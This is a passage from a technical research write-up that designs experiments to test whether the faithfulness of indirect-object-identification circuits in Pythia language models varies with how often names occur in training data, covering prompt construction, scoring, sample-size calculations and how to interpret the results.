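
The circuit does better than the full model because the ablation leaves only one path intact from the prompt's words to the Duplicate Token Heads, and that path starts at the second mention of the subject, here "John". The circuit therefore can't detect that "Mary" also repeats, so it always suppresses the subject. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking. When they extracted new circuits for the two variants, they found all the original heads and some additional edges. The edge overlap was 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO.

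Rare names could produce a similar pattern if they caused interference in parts of the model outside the circuit. Ablating those parts would remove the interference, so the circuit would score above 100% faithfulness on the names the full model handles poorly. Detecting this would require the raw logit differences, not just their ratio.

The prompts on which a circuit does worst are another reason to look beyond the average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) computed the KL divergence between circuit and full model for 1 million random pairs of normal and corrupted prompts. For IOI and the Python documentation task, the worst cases were more than five standard deviations from the mean. The largest of a million draws from a normal distribution would also be almost five standard deviations above the mean, so outliers of this size are not very surprising. It is still worth checking whether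 rare names are overrepresented among the worst cases.

### Choosing the names and prompts

A test on IOI could start with Pythia-160M, from which Wu and colleagues have already extracted IOI circuits, and continue with Pythia-1.4b, in which the copying circuits lost the most accuracy on rarer words. Both have versions trained on the ordinary Pile, so a researcher can count names in the actual training data. The prompts could be built as follows:

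1. Choose names that are a single token after a space, and count that token in the Pile with Pythia's tokenizer. Leave out names that are also ordinary words.
2. Sort the names into bands on a logarithmic scale, with gaps between the bands. For example, the rare band could run from 100,000 to 300,000 occurrences, the medium band from 900,000 to 2.7 million, and the common band from 8.1 to 24 million. The exact limits depend on which names are available.
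3. Match the bands for the number of letters and for the gender and ethnic associations of the names.
4. Use every name as the answer in the same templates and in both name orders. With five templates, that makes ten prompts per name. Keep the place and object of each template the same for all names.
5. Create each corrupted prompt by replacing the second mention of the subject with a third name from the subject's band.

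The scale is logarithmic because the effect of additional examples likely depends on how many the model has already seen. Another 100,000 occurrences double the exposure to a name that has 100,000, but hardly matter for one that has 20 million. The gaps allow for small counting errors.

Every name appears in every template, so an easy or difficult template affects all frequency bands equally. So does an unusual object like "the keys", on which GPT-2 small often failed. Drawing templates at random would balance them across bands only on average.

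The usual procedure for choosing corrupted names ignores their frequency, which can confound the test. Rai and colleagues replaced the subject with a name drawn at random from their whole list. If most names on such a list are common, a rare subject usually gets a common replacement. Corrupting the prompt then changes both which name repeats and how common the subject's name is, whereas for common subjects it mostly changes only the repetition.

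### Varying the answer and the distractor separately

In an IOI prompt, the answer and the distractor can each be rare or common. Testing only prompts with two rare names or two common names cancels the output bias towards frequent tokens, but it can't show which name causes a difference. For instance, poor recognition of the distractor might weaken the Duplicate Token Heads, while poor recognition of the answer might affect how well the Name Mover Heads copy it.

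The table gives an invented example with all four combinations. The model loses 0.3 logits when the answer is rare and 0.6 when the distractor is rare. The output bias adds 0.9 logits in favour of whichever name is more common.

| Answer | Distractor | Logit difference, normal prompt | Logit difference, corrupted prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Common | Rare | 3.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
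| Rare | Common | 1.8 | −0.9 | 2.7 |
| Rare | Rare | 2.1 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

On the normal prompts, a rare answer seems to lower the logit difference by 1.2, and a rare distractor seems to raise it by 0.3. Both figures are wrong because they include the bias. No name repeats in the corrupted prompts, so any logit difference there between the two original names comes from the bias. Subtracting this bias shows that a rare answer lowers the logit difference by 0.3 and a rare distractor lowers it by 0.6.

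Rai and colleagues' faithfulness formula makes this correction automatically, because *m*(∅) is the logit difference on the corrupted prompt. The simple ratio of logit differences lacks the correction, which matters when a researcher sorts prompts by answer frequency.

### Testing a fixed circuit and a circuit for each band

One test is to extract a circuit using common names and measure its faithfulness in every frequency band. This shows whether a circuit found in the usual way is less faithful on rare names.

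The circuit should come from common names only, because a circuit from mixed prompts can combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this in GPT-2 small with IOI and a task of completing a repeated sequence. The IOI circuit scored 0.63 on IOI but 0.24 on sequence completion, and the sequence-completion circuit scored 0.60 on its own task but −0.47 on IOI. A circuit of the same size from an equal mixture of the two tasks' prompts scored 0.63 on both. With only 30% IOI prompts in the mixture, the circuit reached 88% of the dedicated IOI circuit's score. Similarly, if rare and common names had separate mechanisms, a circuit from all names could contain both and still be faithful in every frequency band.

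The other test extracts a circuit from each band and scores it on all the bands. Two circuits should always be compared on the same test prompts, as in the study by Rai and colleagues, so that the difficulty of the names affects both. This also reduces noise, because a prompt that is hard for both circuits hardly changes the difference between them. The comparison needs a few further precautions:

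- The circuits should have the same number of edges, and the researcher should repeat the test at several sizes. Otherwise, a larger circuit could do better on every band simply because of its size.
- The names used to extract a circuit should not appear in its test prompts. To avoid wasting names, a researcher can split each band in half, extract a circuit from each half and test it on the other.
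- Several circuits should come from separate sets of prompts within each band. The differences between their scores show how much variation comes from extraction, which the noise floors of Rai and colleagues leave out.
- A circuit for an unrelated task should serve as a negative control, to show how well a circuit can score without any connection to IOI.

The negative control matters because circuits for different tasks can share many components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five models with up to 4 billion parameters. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks and were found with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With another discovery method, the difference was 5.4 points. Therefore, if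 ablating the rare-name circuit also reduced accuracy on common names, that would be poor evidence for a shared mechanism.

Running a circuit alone seems to distinguish tasks more reliably than comparing the selected edges, since the sequence circuit scored −0.47 on IOI. Li and Subramani found that circuits two discovery methods produced for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while circuits EAP-IG produced for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The test should therefore use the same discovery method for every band and give the scores more weight than the overlap. A positive control with two known mechanisms, like the one Makou and colleagues built, would show whether the test can detect a real difference.

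### Results to report for each band

For each band, a study should report the full model's accuracy, the logit differences of the full model and the circuit on normal and corrupted prompts, and the circuit's faithfulness. Readers can then tell whether a change in the faithfulness ratio came from the circuit or the full model.

An analysis of individual names also needs a score for each prompt, and the ratio for a single prompt is unstable. A better choice divides each prompt's error by the average response in its band:

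$$s_i = F + \frac{c_i - F\,m_i}{\bar m}$$

Here *c*<sub>i</sub> and *m*<sub>i</sub> are the logit differences of the circuit and the full model on prompt *i*, after subtracting the corrupted baseline. *F* is the band's faithfulness as a ratio of means, and *m̄* is the full model's mean in the band. The scores *s*<sub>i</sub> average exactly to *F*, and a near-zero *m*<sub>i</sub> cannot produce an enormous score. If *F* is 0.9, *m̄* is 3.0, and a prompt has *m*<sub>i</sub> = 0.01 and *c*<sub>i</sub> = 0.5, the ordinary ratio *c*<sub>i</sub>/*m*<sub>i</sub> is 50, but *s*<sub>i</sub> is 1.06.

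A regression can then use the actual counts instead of only three bands:

$$s_i = \alpha + \beta_A \log_{10} N_A + \beta_D \log_{10} N_D + \text{template} + \text{order} + u_A + v_D + \varepsilon_i$$

*N*<sub>A</sub> and *N*<sub>D</sub> are the counts of the answer and the distractor, *u*<sub>A</sub> and *v*<sub>D</sub> account for differences between names unrelated to frequency, and ε<sub>i</sub> is the remaining error. If β<sub>A</sub> is 0.05, faithfulness rises by five percentage points each time the answer becomes ten times as common. The regression assumes a steady trend and could miss a threshold, so the results for the bands remain useful.

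To check for selective contribution scaling, a researcher can compare rare-name and common-name prompts to which the full model responds equally strongly. If the circuit is equally faithful on both sets, the overall drop in faithfulness probably reflects weaker responses to rare names. If a gap remains, the circuit may be missing something specific to rare names. The comparison is not conclusive because common-name prompts with weak responses may be unusual in other ways.

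### How many names a test needs

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a difference of 0.1 in faithfulness between two bands, such as 0.90 against 0.80, and the standard deviation of the prompt scores is 0.4. For a test with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the standard formula gives the number of independent prompts per band:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 0.16}{0.01} \approx 251$$

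Both inputs are assumptions. The 0.1 is a choice about which differences matter. It is smaller than the 17-point drop in the Pythia-1.4b copying circuits, which 87 independent prompts per band would be enough to detect. The standard deviation of 0.4 is plausible given the noise floors that Rai and colleagues reported. With 200 prompts, a noise floor is about 0.196 times the standard deviation, so the median floor of 5.9 points and maximum of 9.6 across the seven IOI variants in GPT-2 small imply standard deviations of about 0.30 and 0.49.

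A comparison that includes a band of rare fillers may need more prompts. If that band's mean logit difference is half as large but the circuit's errors are equally large in logits, the standard deviation of its faithfulness doubles to 0.8. The test then needs 628 independent prompts in each band.

These numbers apply only if every prompt has different names. If a model has learned a poor representation of one name, all ten prompts with that name will tend to score badly for the same reason. They provide ten measurements of one name but only one example of what happens to rare names. With *k* prompts per name and a correlation of ρ between the scores of prompts that share a name, the required number of prompts grows by a factor of

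$$1 + (k - 1)\rho$$

If we also assume that ρ is 0.2, using ten prompts per name multiplies the required number of prompts by 2.8, to about 700 prompts from 70 names. The next table shows other combinations.

| Prompts per name | Names per band | Prompts per band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 | 251 |
| 5 | 90 | 452 |
| 10 | 70 | 703 |
| 50 | 54 | 2,713 |

Adding more prompts per name soon stops helping. With fewer than about 50 names in each band, a test can't reliably detect a difference of 0.1, however many prompts it uses. If an IOI list contains only 20 rare names and the test compares them with 20 common ones, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is about 0.16, even with millions of prompts.

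If each distractor also occurs in ten prompts and adds a correlation of 0.1, the factor rises from 2.8 to 3.7, and the test needs about 930 prompts from 93 names per band. A small pilot study could replace these guesses with measured correlations. The final analysis should bootstrap over whole names instead of individual prompts, since otherwise the noise floor will be too low.

The supply of names is probably a tighter limit than computing time. Three bands of 93 names require 279 single-token, unambiguous names, matched for length and social associations. If the rare band has too few names, comparing two large bands is better than comparing three small ones.

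### Choosing a checkpoint

Frequency bands should be compared at the same point in training, because circuits change as a model learns. Li and Subramani extracted a separate circuit for each prompt at different checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2-1B. They measured the share of each circuit made up of components that recurred across prompts for the same task. This share peaked within the first 32 billion tokens of training and then declined. A circuit from an early checkpoint may therefore be a poor guide to how consistently the finished model uses the same components.

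They also tried to measure how much the model needed each circuit by comparing the accuracy lost when they ablated the circuit with the accuracy lost when they ablated random components. The results were hard to interpret because OLMo-2-1B performed at around chance for most of its training. A frequency test has the same problem at any checkpoint where the model cannot yet do the task with rare names. Before comparing circuits, a researcher should check that the full model's accuracy is well above chance in every frequency band.

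At an intermediate checkpoint, the count should include only the text the model has seen by then. A name that occurs 200,000 times in the whole corpus has occurred about 100,000 times halfway through training, as often as a name half as common has by the end. If faithfulness depends on the number of exposures, the circuit should be about equally faithful on the more common name at the halfway point and the rarer name at the end, apart from changes that affect all names as training continues.

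### How to interpret the results

The table shows four clear outcomes. In each case, the researcher compares rare names with common ones and tests circuits in both directions.

| Full model on rare names | Common-name circuit on rare names | Rare-name circuit on common names | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller logit difference | About as faithful as on common names | Works | The same mechanism has a weaker effect |
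| Little change | Less faithful, but a larger common-name circuit works | Works | The mechanism is shared, but the smaller circuit lacks parts that matter more for rare names |
| Little change | Fails at every size well below the full model | Fails at every such size | The mechanisms are at least partly different |
| Little change | About as faithful as on common names | Works | Frequency has no detectable effect in the range tested |

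The full model's logit difference and the circuit's faithfulness may both fall. Selective contribution scaling could explain a moderate drop in faithfulness, so the comparison at equal response strength matters most in this case. Faithfulness far above 100% on rare names suggests that the ablation has removed interference, as in the DoubleIO prompts.

If a circuit fails to transfer in only one direction, that is weak evidence for separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues note that one circuit may include everything the other needs, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap. They treat only failure in both directions as strong evidence for a difference, and even then the circuits need not be completely separate. In the seven pairs that failed both ways, the overlap between circuits was 0.30 to 0.48, compared with 0.58 for circuits from two halves of the same variant and 0.026 for random sets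 of edges. A model may also have several interchangeable circuits for the same task, so a failure should count as evidence only if circuits from different samples of the same band do transfer to each other.

A researcher who suspects two mechanisms could also group prompts by the model's behaviour. Rai and colleagues clustered prompts by which edges mattered for each one, without using the variant labels. In all seven pairs that failed in both directions, the clusters largely separated the two variants. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. If clusters of IOI prompts matched the frequency bands, that would support a real difference between the bands, but the absence of such clusters would be only weak evidence against one.

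A flat result is good evidence that frequency has little effect only if the confidence interval is narrow. A test can miss a real difference, especially with few names. Showing that the difference between two bands is smaller than 0.1 takes about 274 independent prompts per band instead of 251, under the same assumptions and if the true difference is zero. With ten prompts per name and a correlation of 0.2, that rises to about 770 prompts from 77 names per band.

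Even a precise flat result would not prove that the model follows a general rule, because every name in the proposed bands occurs at least 100,000 times in the Pile. If a model needs only 1,000 examples to learn a name, a model that had learned each name separately would produce the same flat line as one that follows a general rule. The result would show that the circuit's faithfulness doesn't depend on frequency between 100,000 and 24 million occurrences, but it would leave rarer names untested.

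Testing much rarer names, or invented ones, would give better evidence about a general rule. Most of these names consist of several tokens, and the model may process multi-token names differently regardless of frequency. They should therefore be compared with common names that the tokenizer splits into the same number of tokens. The test would also need longer templates or aligned positions for the ablation, and a score for the whole name instead of its first token, because two names can share a first token.
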